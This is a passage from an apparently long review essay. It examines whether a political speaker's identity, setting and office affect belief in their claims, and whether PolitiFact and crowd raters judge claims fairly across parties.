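Viewers also seem inclined to believe unfair accusations. *The power of political journalists as deception detectors* describes two experiments, with 209 and 259 participants. In the first, whether people thought an accusation was justified depended on whether they thought the journalist had a motive to deceive. In the second, the journalist falsely accused a politician of evading a question, and whether the politician rebutted the accusation made no difference to most viewers. The exceptions were people who thought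 the politician's manner looked very deceptive or not deceptive at all, and manner is a poor guide to honesty. An interviewer can therefore make viewers more suspicious without making them better at judging who deserves suspicion.

Other researchers showed 202 people an interview in which a politician either answered every question or deceptively evaded one. Viewers who did not identify with the politician thought the evasion was deceptive because the answer was irrelevant to the question. In a second experiment, with 618 participants, the researchers also varied the politician's party. Partisans thought a politician from the opposing party was more deceptive whether or not he had dodged the question. They identified more with a politician from their own party and found his responses more relevant.

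So the party label affected opponents' opinions even when the politician had not been evasive. Both experiments used only an interview setting, so they can't show whether people would have trusted the same politician more at a podium. In the second experiment, the researchers also removed 406 people who failed a check on the version they had seen, about two for every three they kept. Removing people after random assignment can leave the groups no longer comparable, although the researchers removed fairly similar numbers from each group (between 88 and 112).

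### Text, sound and picture

In the mid-1990s, the psychologist Richard Wiseman tested whether people spot lies more easily on television, on radio or in print. He interviewed Sir Robin Day, a British political broadcaster, twice about his favourite film. In one interview Day truthfully said that he adored *Some Like It Hot*. In the other he claimed to love *Gone With the Wind*, which he hated. The BBC broadcast both interviews on television and radio, and *The Daily Telegraph* printed the transcripts.

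Almost 30,000 television viewers telephoned to vote on which interview was truthful, and they split evenly. According to Wiseman, quoted in *Don’t trust your lying eyes…*, 73 per cent of the radio listeners and 64 per cent of the newspaper readers identified the lie. He argues that faces and gestures reveal little about sincerity and that the best clues are in the words. That doesn't explain why radio listeners did better than readers, who had only the words. Perhaps Day's voice also contained clues.

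Wiseman (1996), in *'MegaLab UK'*, argues that results from such large audiences and real media have scientific value. The test is one of the few that changes part of the setting and keeps the words the same. But people chose their own medium, and readers of the *Telegraph* may differ from radio listeners in age, education and other ways. All the participants also judged the same lie by the same man. More than 40,000 people took part, according to the University of Hertfordshire's *Mass participation experiments and public engagement*. That number makes the percentages more precise, but it can't show whether the pattern would hold for a different speaker or lie.

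The vote also measured only discernment. Everyone knew that one of the two interviews was false and had to choose, so a general tendency to believe television would not have changed the result. *Deepfakes Fool Voters* summarises two experiments that come closer to measuring belief. Researchers showed 5,750 Americans fabricated videos of public officials and comparable misinformation as audio or text headlines. The videos fooled people no more than the other formats did. If that holds for genuine recordings, seeing a politician speak may add little to belief. However, these participants were judging events that never took place, which is different from judging whether a real statement is accurate.

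### Convention speeches and debates

In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues used a claim from Donald Trump's speech accepting the 2016 Republican nomination. Trump had suggested that crime was rising dramatically, whereas FBI figures showed a long-term fall. Several weeks after the speech, the researchers randomly assigned each person in two samples, of 1,203 and 2,983 people, to read one of four articles. A control group read about birdwatching. The others read a mock news story, based on a real one from CNN, that contained Trump's claim alone, the claim with a fact-check, or the claim and fact-check followed by objections from his campaign chairman, Paul Manafort.

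Participants then rated how crime had changed on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher numbers meant a larger increase. In the smaller sample, Trump's supporters averaged 4.17 whether they had read about birdwatching or only about his claim. The claim may have had no visible effect on them because they had already heard it so often. Adding a fact-check lowered their average to 3.31, or to about 3.6 when Manafort disputed it. Although the fact-check changed their beliefs, they thought the article was less accurate and less fair when it included one. Every version was a written article, so the experiment can't show how people respond to a convention speech.

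In a second experiment, Nyhan and colleagues asked people to watch the first presidential debate of 2016. Immediately afterwards, they showed everyone Trump's statement that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio, and gave half of them a fact-check. The fact-check reduced the mistaken belief that unemployment had risen in those states. The reduction was 0.54 points on a five-point scale among Trump's supporters and 0.34 among Hillary Clinton's.

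As part of a wider project, the researchers also told people, at random, to watch the debate on C-SPAN without commentary, or on Fox News or MSNBC with or without the discussion that followed. This varied the setting slightly while keeping the candidates' words the same. Compared with C-SPAN, the other four assignments changed beliefs about unemployment by between −0.13 and 0.06 points. The standard errors were about 0.14, so an effect of a quarter of a point could have gone undetected.

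Wintersieck also used a debate, between Chris Christie and Barbara Buono in the 2013 race for governor of New Jersey. The 321 participants watched an edited recording, and in nine versions a banner at the bottom of the screen showed a fact-check. The banner confirmed what a candidate had said, contradicted it or did some of each, and it credited the check to Fox, MSNBC or PolitiFact. People rated a candidate's performance higher after a favourable check and lower after an unfavourable one, while a "half true" rating had the same effect as no check. The source of the check made no difference, but the study had at least ten versions, with an average of about 32 viewers or fewer for each, so Wintersieck could easily have missed an effect.

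Everyone in Wintersieck's experiment watched the same debate, so the setting did not vary. Wintersieck also asked participants about the candidates rather than whether the candidates' statements were true. Nyhan and colleagues, who found almost no change in opinions of Trump, point out that Wintersieck recruited students and used a state election. Trump's fame may also matter, since most people had firm opinions of him long before they saw a fact-check.

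### Office and the expectation of honesty

Experiments on office are even rarer than experiments on setting. Woon's labels gave a speaker's name, party and office together, so he couldn't tell how much the office contributed. *Yes, You Can* comes closer to isolating the effect of office. Researchers in Germany filmed Peer Steinbrück, the finance minister, and a control speaker making true and false statements about politics and general knowledge. They recorded viewers' N400, a brain response that is typically stronger when a word does not fit what a person knows or expects. The difference between responses to the minister's false and true statements was related to how assertive and likeable viewers found him, but only for political statements. The researchers think this is because a finance minister has the power to act on what he says about politics, such as taxes, but not on what he says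 about general knowledge, such as geography.

However, the two men differed in face, voice and fame as well as office. A brain response within half a second of a word also doesn't show whether the person will believe the statement. Someone may notice immediately that a minister's statement is odd and still decide to believe it because a minister ought to know.

A speaker's office can also affect belief in opposite ways. A finance minister knows more about the budget than most people do, but also has more reason to make it look healthy. In an experiment that used only claims of a healthy budget, these effects could cancel out, and researchers could conclude that office doesn't matter even if people were weighing it correctly.

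Expectations of honesty may also vary with the setting. In *Making them pay*, Croco, McDonald and Turitto (2021) used three survey experiments to test whether lying harms politicians more when people have the norm of honesty in mind. *Fact-checking, reputation and political falsehoods in Italy and the US*, an analysis of fact-checkers' records, cites their work as evidence that the prominence of this norm affects how severely voters punish a lie. An oath or a formal hearing might remind people of the norm. But punishing a politician for a known lie is different from doubting a claim, so these results don't show whether people are more sceptical or more trusting of a witness under oath.

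People also disagree about what honesty is. *Tolerance for democratic norm violations increases when sincerity replaces accuracy* distinguishes "fact-speaking", which emphasises accuracy, from "belief-speaking", which emphasises sincerity. If a crowd at a rally wants sincerity and a Senate committee wants accuracy, the crowd could call a false statement honest and the committee could call it dishonest, even if they agreed on the facts. Asking people only whether a politician was "honest" would then make the setting seem to change what they believed, when it had changed how they understood the question.

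### Where false claims turn up

*Fact-checking, reputation and political falsehoods in Italy and the US* compares politicians' scripted claims, such as those in advertisements, press releases, tweets and convention speeches, with interactive ones from debates and interviews. It uses 6,003 ratings of American politicians by PolitiFact and 1,668 ratings of Italian politicians by Pagella Politica, an Italian fact-checking organisation. With other measured factors held constant, scripted claims were 3.2 percentage points less likely to be rated False in the United States and 1.8 points less likely in Italy. About a quarter of the American claims were expected to be rated False, which here includes Pants on Fire, so the American difference is roughly an eighth of the usual rate.

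The paper attributes the difference to politicians protecting their reputations. A falsehood in a prepared text looks deliberate, but a politician who says something false in a debate can call it a slip of the tongue. This is plausible, though people also make more honest mistakes when they speak without notes, and the ratings don't show which falsehoods were deliberate. As with the rating gap between parties, the difference could also come from how checkers choose claims or from the setting's influence on their verdicts.

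Differences in content are a further problem. In *Lying in Politics*, Bucciol and Zarri (2013) studied claims by national politicians from 2007 to 2012 and found that falsehoods and half-truths were both more common in claims about health. They also found that politicians, especially prominent ones, seldom told complete falsehoods but often said things that were only partly true. They call these "black" and "grey" lies, although a rating can't show what the speaker intended. In *False Claims in Politics*, Bucciol (2018) analysed 2,459 PolitiFact ratings of 444 politicians and found that false claims were more likely on elections, health, labour, taxes and values.

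Suppose that fact-checkers rate 40 per cent of health claims and 20 per cent of other claims False, wherever politicians make them. If debates are mostly about health and press releases are mostly about other topics, a larger share of the claims made in debates will be rated False, even though the setting does not affect how checkers rate either kind of claim.

| Setting | Share of claims about health | Health claims rated False | Other claims rated False | All claims rated False |
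|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debates | 70% | 40% | 20% | 34% |
| Press releases | 30% | 40% | 20% | 26% |

Debates look eight points worse in this example, more than twice the difference in the American data, even though the setting has no effect on any claim. Comparing claims on the same topic only partly solves the problem, because those claims can still differ. A candidate in a debate may attack an opponent's health plan from memory, while a press release quotes the cost of the candidate's own plan. The Italian and American analysis adjusts for how many numbers a claim contains and whether the speaker's party has a strong reputation on the issue. Both were related to the ratings, which suggests that content matters a good deal. But two claims can match on both measures and still have little else in common.

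### Changing only the setting

Very few studies change only the setting. Wiseman changed the medium used to present a single lie, Clementson and Xie changed whether a journalist made an accusation, and Nyhan and colleagues changed the network on which people watched a debate. None compared the same words in a speech and an interview, or in an advertisement and sworn testimony.

To test whether the setting changes belief, researchers could record several little-known politicians each saying the same 40 factual sentences, half of them true, once from a podium and once in reply to an interviewer. Participants would hear each sentence only once, in a randomly chosen setting, and judge whether it was true. Each sentence would have to mean the same thing in both settings, so researchers could use "unemployment in Ohio fell last year" but not "we fixed it".

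Other groups could read the sentences with only a label changed, such as "in a campaign advertisement" or "under oath to a Senate committee". That would measure what people expect of a setting separately from the effects of voice and delivery. Changing a politician's caption from "state senator" to "state treasurer" would test the effect of office in the same way.

Varying the channel at random is practical. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* presented 32 speeches by Trump and Joe Biden in seven combinations of text, sound and picture. Participants judged whether each speech was real or fabricated, so a false claim that Trump had really made would count as real. The same design with a question about accuracy would fill part of the gap.

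Such an experiment need not be enormous. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 55 per cent in "true" answers, at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, researchers would need about this many judgements in each setting:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

If each person judged ten sentences in each of two settings, 157 people would be enough in principle, but a real study would need more because some people are more trusting than others and some sentences are easier to believe. Researchers should also count hits and false alarms separately, to see whether an interviewer's presence changes how readily the audience believes statements or how well it tells true ones from false ones.

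## Do professional fact-checkers judge the speaker or the claim?

Professional fact-checkers research a claim before they rate it, so they have much more evidence than someone who reads a politician's sentence on a screen. An ideal judge with that much evidence would hardly need to know who was speaking. But PolitiFact's staff know who made a claim from the time they choose it until the editors vote on its rating. They have long given Republicans worse ratings than Democrats.

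### From a claim to a vote

PolitiFact described its procedure in its 2020 application for certification by the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), the profession's main standards body. Bigot (2020), in *PolitiFact*, assessed the application. Staff look for claims in speeches, transcripts, press releases, television and social media, and readers send in suggestions. Staff ask whether a claim is verifiable and significant, whether people are likely to repeat it, and whether it sounds wrong. PolitiFact also checks the party in power and people who habitually mislead more often, so the speaker openly affects which claims it selects. The speaker can also affect selection less openly, because people are more likely to repeat a claim by a president than the same claim by a county commissioner, and a statistic may sound wrong to a journalist partly because of who is quoting it.

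A reporter then researches the claim and asks the speaker for evidence. Under Adair's principles, the burden of proof is on the person who made the claim. Two politicians who say the same thing could therefore get different ratings if only one has a press office that can find the supporting study. The difference would come from the evidence and not from bias, although the claim is equally true in both cases.

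Justin Peters of the *Columbia Journalism Review* watched the last stage in August 2012 and described it in *How ‘half true’ happens* (2012). Adair and two other editors were rating a claim by Nikki Haley, then governor of South Carolina. She had said at the Republican convention that President Obama and his National Labor Relations Board sued the aircraft maker Boeing for opening a plant in her state. Adair began by reading out the claim, with Haley's name in it.

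The editors worked through a checklist. They agreed that the claim wasn't literally true, because the board had filed a complaint, not a lawsuit. They then asked whether it could be read another way, and Adair suggested that "sued" could be shorthand for a similar legal process. Next they asked whether the reporter had contacted Haley. Her spokesman had replied that Obama was responsible for the board because presidents appoint its members. Finally they asked how PolitiFact had ruled on similar claims, which had apparently been rated Half True. All three editors chose Half True, as the reporter had recommended.

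The speaker's identity could probably influence editors most when they consider whether a claim can be read another way. An editor who trusts a speaker might accept loose wording as shorthand, while one who distrusts the speaker might see the same wording as an attempt to mislead. Peters's account gives no sign that this happened to Haley. Looking up earlier rulings should make editors more consistent, provided that those rulings were fair. If editors had been too hard on one party's exaggerations, they would repeat the mistake by following precedent.

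PolitiFact adds each rating it publishes to the speaker's public record. Holan (2018), in *PolitiFact is not biased*, wrote that these records "have no bearing" on how staff rate the next statement. That is a statement of policy, and editors who have rated a politician dozens of times still remember their earlier findings.

The IFCN requires its members to apply the same standards to equivalent claims "regardless of who made the claim". As evidence that it does this, PolitiFact submitted ten of its own fact-checks, five of Democrats and five of Republicans. It had rated nine of them Mostly False or worse. Bigot found no example of unfair treatment, but the test was weak because PolitiFact chose the examples and no two of them were equivalent claims by politicians from different parties.

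### The rating gap

In *Politifact Language Audit*, Card, Lin and Smith (2018) analysed about 10,000 PolitiFact articles on Democrats and Republicans, most of them from 2010 to 2017. PolitiFact had published about 1.4 times as many articles on Republicans as on Democrats. After adjusting for that, Democrats appeared more often than expected in each of the three truest rating categories, and Republicans more often than expected in each of the three falsest. Barack Obama's most common rating was Mostly True, and Donald Trump's was False.

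Conservative critics have counted more recent ratings. In *When ‘Fact-Checkers’ Are Weaponized Partisan Public Relations* (2025), Tim Graham, who edits the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters, reported that PolitiFact checked Republicans 68 times and Democrats 23 times in the first five months of 2025. It rated 85 per cent of the Republicans' claims and 39 per cent of the Democrats' claims Mostly False or worse. NewsBusters published the underlying count, along with figures for 2024, in *'Nonpartisan'??* (2025) and continued it in *PARTISAN TILT* (2025) and *Zero Lies!* (2026).

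| Period | Republicans rated Mostly False or worse | Democrats rated Mostly False or worse |
|---|---|---|
| January to September 2024 | 88 of 107 (82%) | 31 of 75 (41%) |
| October to December 2024 | 36 of 40 (90%) | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| January to May 2025 | 58 of 68 (85%) | 9 of 23 (39%) |
| June to October 2025 | 52 of 62 (84%) | 4 of 21 (19%) |
| January to March 2026 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 0 of 11 (0%) |

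The Democrats' percentages vary a lot because they are based on few checks, but the gap is large in every period. Trump accounts for some of the gap. In the first five months of 2025, PolitiFact checked him 24 times and rated every claim Mostly False or worse. Without him, the Republican figure falls from 85 to 77 per cent (34 of 44), still about twice the Democratic figure.

Graham also compares two presidents at the same point in their terms. PolitiFact rated 50 of Trump's 54 claims Mostly False or worse between January and late October 2025, compared with 14 of Joe Biden's 34 in the same months of 2021. Both men held the same office, but their ratings could still differ because they made different claims.

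Graham concedes that some of the checks identified false statements, and NewsBusters says its count isn't meant to show that PolitiFact got individual facts wrong. They mainly object to whom PolitiFact chooses to check. PolitiFact rated Trump False for calling Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York, a communist. Graham objects that Democrats can call Trump a fascist every day without being checked.

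PolitiFact says it follows the news and the falsehoods when choosing what to check. Hine (2025), in *'How about a little less Trump?'*, told readers that staff try to choose claims from across the political spectrum "without keeping count". Graham calls the lack of a count an excuse. PolitiFact's policy of checking the party in power more often can't explain why it checked more Republicans than Democrats in 2024, when Biden was president. Its policy on people who habitually mislead might explain it, since Trump was running for office that year.

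According to Holan, PolitiFact also tends to check a party more often after it makes a series of inaccurate statements. Past verdicts therefore influence whom PolitiFact checks next, even if they don't influence its ratings. A politician whom checkers once judged too harshly would attract more checks.

### Three causes of the same gap

The same gap between two parties' ratings can come from a difference in how accurate their politicians are, in which claims checkers select or in how checkers judge those claims. Suppose that politicians in each party make 1,000 checkable claims, and that 200 of party B's are false. Checkers examine 20 per cent of B's false claims and 5 per cent of its true ones, or 40 of each, and rate them all correctly. They therefore rate 50 per cent of B's checked claims false. The table shows three ways in which the figure for party A could be 80 per cent.

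| What differs about party A | A's false claims | False claims checked | True claims checked | Rated false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It says more false things | 500 | 100 | 25 | 100 of 125 (80%) |
| Checkers pick more of its false claims | 200 | 160 | 40 | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Checkers judge it more harshly | 200 | 40 | 40 | 64 of 80 (80%) |

In the last row, checkers wrongly rate 24 of A's 40 true claims false. Someone who saw only the archived ratings would find 80 per cent of A's checked claims and 50 per cent of B's rated false in all three cases. The number of checks differs, but that doesn't identify the cause either, because an organisation may check one party more often for unrelated reasons, such as which party is in power.

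Card and colleagues looked for signs of bias in the wording of PolitiFact's articles. They acknowledge that their analysis can't detect bias in the verdicts or in PolitiFact's choice of claims. After removing all quotations, they trained a program to guess from an article's words whether it was about a Democrat or a Republican. The program was right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for always guessing Republican, but it relied mostly on names, party labels and the rating. With those words removed, its accuracy fell to 65 per cent.

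Among the remaining clues, "claim", "actually" and "however" pointed towards a Republican, while "source", "reported" and "statistics" pointed towards a Democrat. The researchers thought this might reflect the parties' different ratings, since a writer explaining why something is false needs words like "actually". They found no significant difference between articles on the two parties in the proportions of positive and negative words, and similar amounts of hedging. Another program, which looks for phrases typical of political ideologies, found slightly more right-leaning than left-leaning language, even in articles on Democrats.

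The Knight Foundation, which funds journalism, paid for this work through a grant to PolitiFact. Noah Smith, one of the researchers, told Poynter, the institute that owns PolitiFact, that they might have found nothing because there was nothing to find or because their tools were too weak. A more basic limit of the study is that editors could be too harsh on one party and still explain each rating in neutral prose, so an even tone is weak evidence that the ratings are fair.

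Much of the independent evidence on whether Republicans really say more false things concerns what people share. Research shows that conservatives consume and share most of the content from unreliable news sites. But sharing a link is different from making a claim in a speech, and someone has to decide which sites are unreliable. People could dispute that choice as biased too.

### Whom PolitiFact checks

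Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*, tested whether PolitiFact disproportionately targets Republicans in Congress. Earlier studies often included only politicians who had been fact-checked at least once. Greene and colleagues included every member of Congress from 2018 to 2021 and counted each member's fact-checks per year.

Most members of Congress received no fact-checks. A fifth of members received 90 per cent of the checks, and Bernie Sanders received more than all the members from 22 states combined. Congressional leaders and former presidential candidates received about two more checks a year than otherwise similar members, and members whom the Associated Press mentioned more often also received more. Party made almost no difference. Republicans received 0.03 more checks a year than comparable Democrats (95 per cent confidence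 interval −0.09 to 0.16).

That interval does not rule out a substantial difference, because the average member received only 0.38 checks a year. The upper end would mean that PolitiFact checked Republicans more often than comparable Democrats by about 40 per cent of the average rate. The researchers also controlled for the toxicity of members' Facebook posts and how often they linked to low-quality news sites. These controls are a sensible way to test whether PolitiFact treats similar politicians alike, but if the parties behave differently online, they remove part of that difference from the comparison.

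Greene and colleagues conclude that PolitiFact's selection is unlikely to bias measures built on its ratings, but this goes further than their data allow. They counted how many times PolitiFact checked each member but did not examine which claims it chose. In the example above, even if checkers examined 80 claims from each party, they could create the whole gap by picking 64 false claims and 16 true ones from party A and 40 of each from party B. The study also leaves out presidents, so it can't settle the argument about Trump. Greene and colleagues say they did not test whether PolitiFact rates the parties differently.

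They recommend that fact-checkers add claims from a random sample of members and record the statements they considered but didn't check. That record would be especially useful because outsiders could use it to compare the claims PolitiFact picked with those it passed over.

Fact-checkers also choose whom the claims are about. In *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes had checked between 2008 and 2023 for the names of politicians. False statements, including those rated Half True, were 88 per cent more likely than true ones to mention a Democrat and 27 per cent less likely to mention a Republican. False statements that named politicians also tended to favour Republicans. As with the rating gap, the cause is unclear. People may be spreading more false attacks on Democrats, or fact-checkers may be more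 inclined to pick them.

### What the pattern might reveal about motives

In *Why Us and not Them?*, the economists Andreottola and Louis-Sidois (2025) tried to infer a fact-checker's motives from the pattern of its checks. In their data, covering Obama's first term, PolitiFact checked about 2,200 claims by Republicans and 1,200 by Democrats. It rated 69 per cent of the Republicans' claims and 56 per cent of the Democrats' claims Half True or worse.

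In the model, two politicians compete for votes, and at least one of them has a fact that helps her case. A politician without one can admit it or invent one. The fact-checker chooses one politician's statement to check and tells voters whether it is true before they vote. A politician caught inventing a fact loses the election and also incurs a "shame cost".

Consider first a neutral fact-checker who simply wants to catch as many falsehoods as possible. Call the share of false statements *q*(D) for the Democrat and *q*(R) for the Republican. If *q*(R) were higher, the fact-checker would always check the Republican. She would then stop inventing facts, because she would always get caught, and the fact-checker would have no reason to keep checking her. The situation is stable only when the fact-checker has no preference about whom to check:

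*q*(D) = *q*(R)

A neutral fact-checker should find the same share of falsehoods on each side, even if one side has fewer true facts to use. PolitiFact found different shares, and Andreottola and Louis-Sidois conclude that this pattern is inconsistent with an impartial fact-checker.

It doesn't follow that PolitiFact favours Democrats. Suppose the fact-checker gains 1 from catching a Republican's falsehood but a larger amount, *v*, from catching a Democrat's. The condition becomes:

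*v* × *q*(D) = *q*(R)

With PolitiFact's figures, *v* is 0.69 / 0.56, or about 1.23. A fact-checker who was slightly keener to catch Democrats would therefore find fewer falsehoods among them, because Democrats would be more careful. This version also reproduces the larger number of checks on Republicans if the shame cost is low and Republicans more often lack a true fact. The economists suggest that PolitiFact may have this preference because its readers lean left and it wants to correct the false claims they are most likely to hear.

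A strong bias the other way could produce the same pattern. A fact-checker with that bias would gain from confirming Democrats' true claims and exposing Republicans' false ones. The numbers alone aren't enough to tell which bias is present.

The argument against neutrality depends on politicians giving up falsehoods when fact-checkers scrutinise them more. Most members of Congress went years without a check, so the threat of one must have been faint. It may not have deterred Trump either. In the experiments by Swire and colleagues, correcting his false claims hardly changed his supporters' voting intentions. If politicians lose few votes over fact-checks, an impartial organisation could go on finding more falsehoods on one side indefinitely. PolitiFact also looks for claims that matter and that people wonder about, so catching falsehoods isn't its only aim.

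The economists' model also assumes that the fact-checker can choose whom to check but can't influence the result, so it can't be used to test whether one side is judged more harshly. It can't reveal whether the fact-checker picks one side's weakest claims either, because the economists assume that this doesn't happen. Their figures of 56 and 69 per cent depend on counting Half True as false, whereas NewsBusters counts only Mostly False and below.

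In the model, voters do best when the fact-checker concentrates on the politician who is more likely to lack a true fact, and checks her just enough to stop her inventing one. It is therefore not obvious that a good fact-checker should aim for equal numbers of checks or equal shares of false ratings.

### When two organisations check the same claim

If PolitiFact judged one party more harshly than other organisations did, their verdicts on the same claim should differ. Reported agreement varies considerably between studies, but two found that it was high. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, collected 22,349 articles from Snopes and PolitiFact and found 749 claims that both had checked. After they adjusted for minor differences between the rating scales, only one pair of verdicts conflicted. A table in the American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement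 during U.S. presidential campaigns* covers 150 claims from advertisements in the 2008 and 2012 campaigns. Every combination of PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker agreed on at least 95 per cent of the claims they had in common.

Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, found much less agreement when she compared PolitiFact with the *Post*'s Fact Checker on statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential race. According to an appendix by Lee and colleagues, she collected 1,178 articles from PolitiFact and 325 from the *Post*, and two people then marked which statements matched. Both organisations had checked only about one statement in ten.

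The abstract of an earlier draft, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gives the agreement on shared claims as a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. Kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For instance, if two organisations would agree on 25 per cent of claims by chance, a kappa of 0.52 means they actually agree on 64 per cent. Lim considered this level of agreement much too low by social science standards.

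The studies' results differ partly because they define agreement differently. Lee and colleagues didn't count small differences in rating as disagreements, whereas a kappa calculated on a detailed scale can count Half True against Mostly False as one. The material also differs, since Snopes checks many online rumours, which are often plainly false, while candidates tend to say things that are partly true. In the published paper, Lim found that the two organisations agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths but less on claims in the middle of the scale, such as Haley's.

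High agreement makes it less likely that PolitiFact is unusually harsh on Republicans. But it can't rule out a bias that all the organisations share, because their journalists all know who is speaking and may have similar political views. Low agreement in the middle of the scale is evidence of partisan bias only if the disagreements consistently hurt one party. To find out, researchers would have to compare the two organisations' ratings of the same claims separately for Democrats and Republicans.

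Louis-Sidois's earlier work suggests that how fact-checkers choose claims is a bigger concern than how they rate them. He found that fact-checkers share the political leaning of their media outlets, but generally agree when they assess the same claim.

None of this measures the cue effect among professionals. No published experiment appears to have given professional fact-checkers the same claim with and without the speaker's name, or under different names. The final vote would be the easiest stage to test, because the reporter has already gathered the evidence. Researchers could take finished files from one organisation, remove the names from a random half, and ask editors elsewhere to rate them all. Some files would be hard to disguise. Haley's claim about "Obama and his National Labor Relations Board" sounds Republican even without her name, and her spokesman's reply would also need rewriting.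 For now, the claim that professionals ignore the speaker rests on their stated policy. The main evidence against it is a gap that has several possible causes.

### Politicians whom fact-checkers may not rate

On Facebook and Instagram, whether a post is eligible for fact-checking has depended partly on the speaker's public role. Meta, which owns both, pays outside organisations to rate posts, then labels the ones they find false and shows them to fewer people. But its *Fact-Checked Misinformation* policy exempts speech by politicians. The same false sentence can therefore carry a warning when a shopkeeper posts it but not when a senator does, whatever the fact-checkers think of it.

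Trump became exempt from Meta's fact-checking on November 15, 2022, when he announced that he was running for president. According to a Meta memo obtained by CNN, he would count as a politician as soon as he clearly announced his candidacy, and the exemption would cover his words and any photo or video clearly labelled as his campaign's (Snopes, 2022). Meta justified the exemption by citing its belief in free expression and its view that political speech is already "the most scrutinized speech there is" in mature democracies with a free press (quoted in Poynter, 2022).

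That argument has some force for a presidential candidate, whom journalists would check anyway. It is much weaker for minor politicians, because PolitiFact rarely checked even ordinary members of Congress. The exemption also fits poorly with the IFCN's rule that members should apply equal standards to everyone, although the exemption restricts only which posts members may rate for Meta, not what they publish themselves.

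Meta announced in January 2025 that it was ending the programme in the United States and replacing it with Community Notes written by users. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, complained of too many mistakes and excessive moderation. PolitiFact replied that it had worked independently within a system of labels and penalties that Meta designed, and had continued to check politicians outside that system. XYZ's *Meta’s fact-checking U-turn* reports that a year later Meta had no concrete plans to end the programme in Europe.

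In *“When politicians make claims, we are journalists”*, Gonzalez, Mota and Stremlau (2026) asked European fact-checkers how they deal with the exemption. They interviewed 20 people in ten EU countries between April and July 2025 and used 23 responses to a survey. Nearly 80 per cent of survey respondents said that "journalists" best described the fact-checkers in their organisation. Many interviewees disagreed with the exemption, and one pointed out that users with small audiences could face a fact-check while a politician could spread disinformation without penalty from the platform.

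Most of those who discussed the problem get around it by checking politicians on their own websites, where Meta's rules don't apply, though Facebook users then see no label on the original post. More than 70 per cent of survey respondents working in Meta's programme said their organisation checked politicians often or very often. These figures come from a few people describing their own work, so they may understate the exemption's effect. The researchers also found some interviewees through personal contacts, and non-disclosure agreements stopped others from speaking freely about the platforms.

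Fact-checkers also have to decide who counts as a politician. Meta's definition covers candidates, office holders, many of their senior appointees, and parties and their leaders. One interviewee complained that you could qualify by standing for a local council and then "lie your heart out". When the interviewee's organisation objected, Meta let it rate people who had never held office or whose party had never won a seat, at least until an election was called. Another fact-checker called politicians' private profiles a grey area. That fact-checker's organisation may sometimes have rated posts it wasn't supposed to, but Meta never asked it to remove a rating.

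## Do crowds of lay raters do better?

Professional fact-checkers are too few to keep up with what politicians and their followers post, and critics suspect that the fact-checkers share a political outlook. Researchers and social media companies have therefore tried asking many ordinary people to rate claims instead. These people have partisan biases too, but if a speaker's supporters and opponents are wrong in opposite directions, averaging their ratings could remove much of the error.

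### When errors cancel

The table uses a hypothetical example in which ten people rate a politician's claim from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), and the evidence supports a rating of 60. The speaker's supporters rate it 15 points too high and opponents rate it 15 points too low. In the last row, everyone is also too trusting, which raises each rating by another 10 points.

| Crowd | Each supporter's rating | Each opponent's rating | Average | Error |
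|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 supporters, 5 opponents | 75 | 45 | 60 | 0 |
| 7 supporters, 3 opponents | 75 | 45 | 66 | +6 |
| 5 supporters, 5 opponents, all too trusting | 85 | 55 | 70 | +10 |

As a formula:

average rating = correct rating + *s* + (*p* − *q*) × *b* + random error

Here *s* is the error that everyone shares, *b* is the size of the partisan error, and *p* and *q* are the proportions of supporters and opponents in the crowd. Adding people reduces only the random error. A thousand raters with the same seven-to-three split would still be 6 points too high on average.

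An unbalanced crowd is easy to correct if the raters' parties are known. Averaging each party's ratings separately and taking the midpoint gives 60 again. But reweighting can't remove an error that both parties make.

The formula also assumes that the two sides' errors are equally large. In Woon's experiment, naming the speaker raised belief among the speaker's party more than it lowered belief among the other party, so it would have raised average belief even in a balanced crowd.

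The result also depends on how the answers are combined. If everyone in the first crowd voted "true" if their rating was above 50 and "false" if it was below, the vote would be tied five to five, even though the average rating is exactly right.

### Paid raters and politicians' claims

Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020), in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, had about 600 Americans on Mechanical Turk rate the truth of 120 statements from PolitiFact and 60 by Australian politicians. Raters saw the statement, the speaker's name and the year, but not the party. They had to cite a web page for each answer, using a search engine from which the researchers had removed sites with the professional fact-checkers' verdicts. Ten people judged each statement on each of three scales, with three, six and 101 levels.

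Individual raters agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance, but their averages clearly separated statements with PolitiFact's three truest ratings from those with its three falsest. The averages couldn't reliably separate neighbouring ratings, such as False and Pants on Fire. Averaging worked better than taking the median or the most common answer, and the most common answer tended to rate false statements as truer than they were.

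In this crowd, 47 per cent leaned towards the Democrats and 22.5 per cent towards the Republicans. If everyone else was neutral, about a quarter of any partisan error would remain after averaging (0.473 − 0.225 = 0.25). Roitero and colleagues compared how well different groups told true from false, but did not test whether raters favoured their own party's politicians. Liberals did better than conservatives, but the differences between supporters of different parties were not significant. PolitiFact and an Australian fact-checking organisation supplied the correct answers, so if their verdicts leaned left, liberals would have seemed better at telling true from false than they were.

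In *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks* (2022), Draws, La Barbera and colleagues tested directly whether raters favoured their own party's statements. 302 Americans completed the new experiment, which used the same 180 statements. Raters knew who had made each statement and said how much they liked that person, but the researchers don't mention showing them the speaker's party. They found no significant interaction between the rater's party and the statement's party (p = 0.112). Soprano also reports no interaction in *In Crowd Veritas* (2023, revised 2025), but this doctoral thesis describes the same experiment, so it doesn't independently confirm the result.

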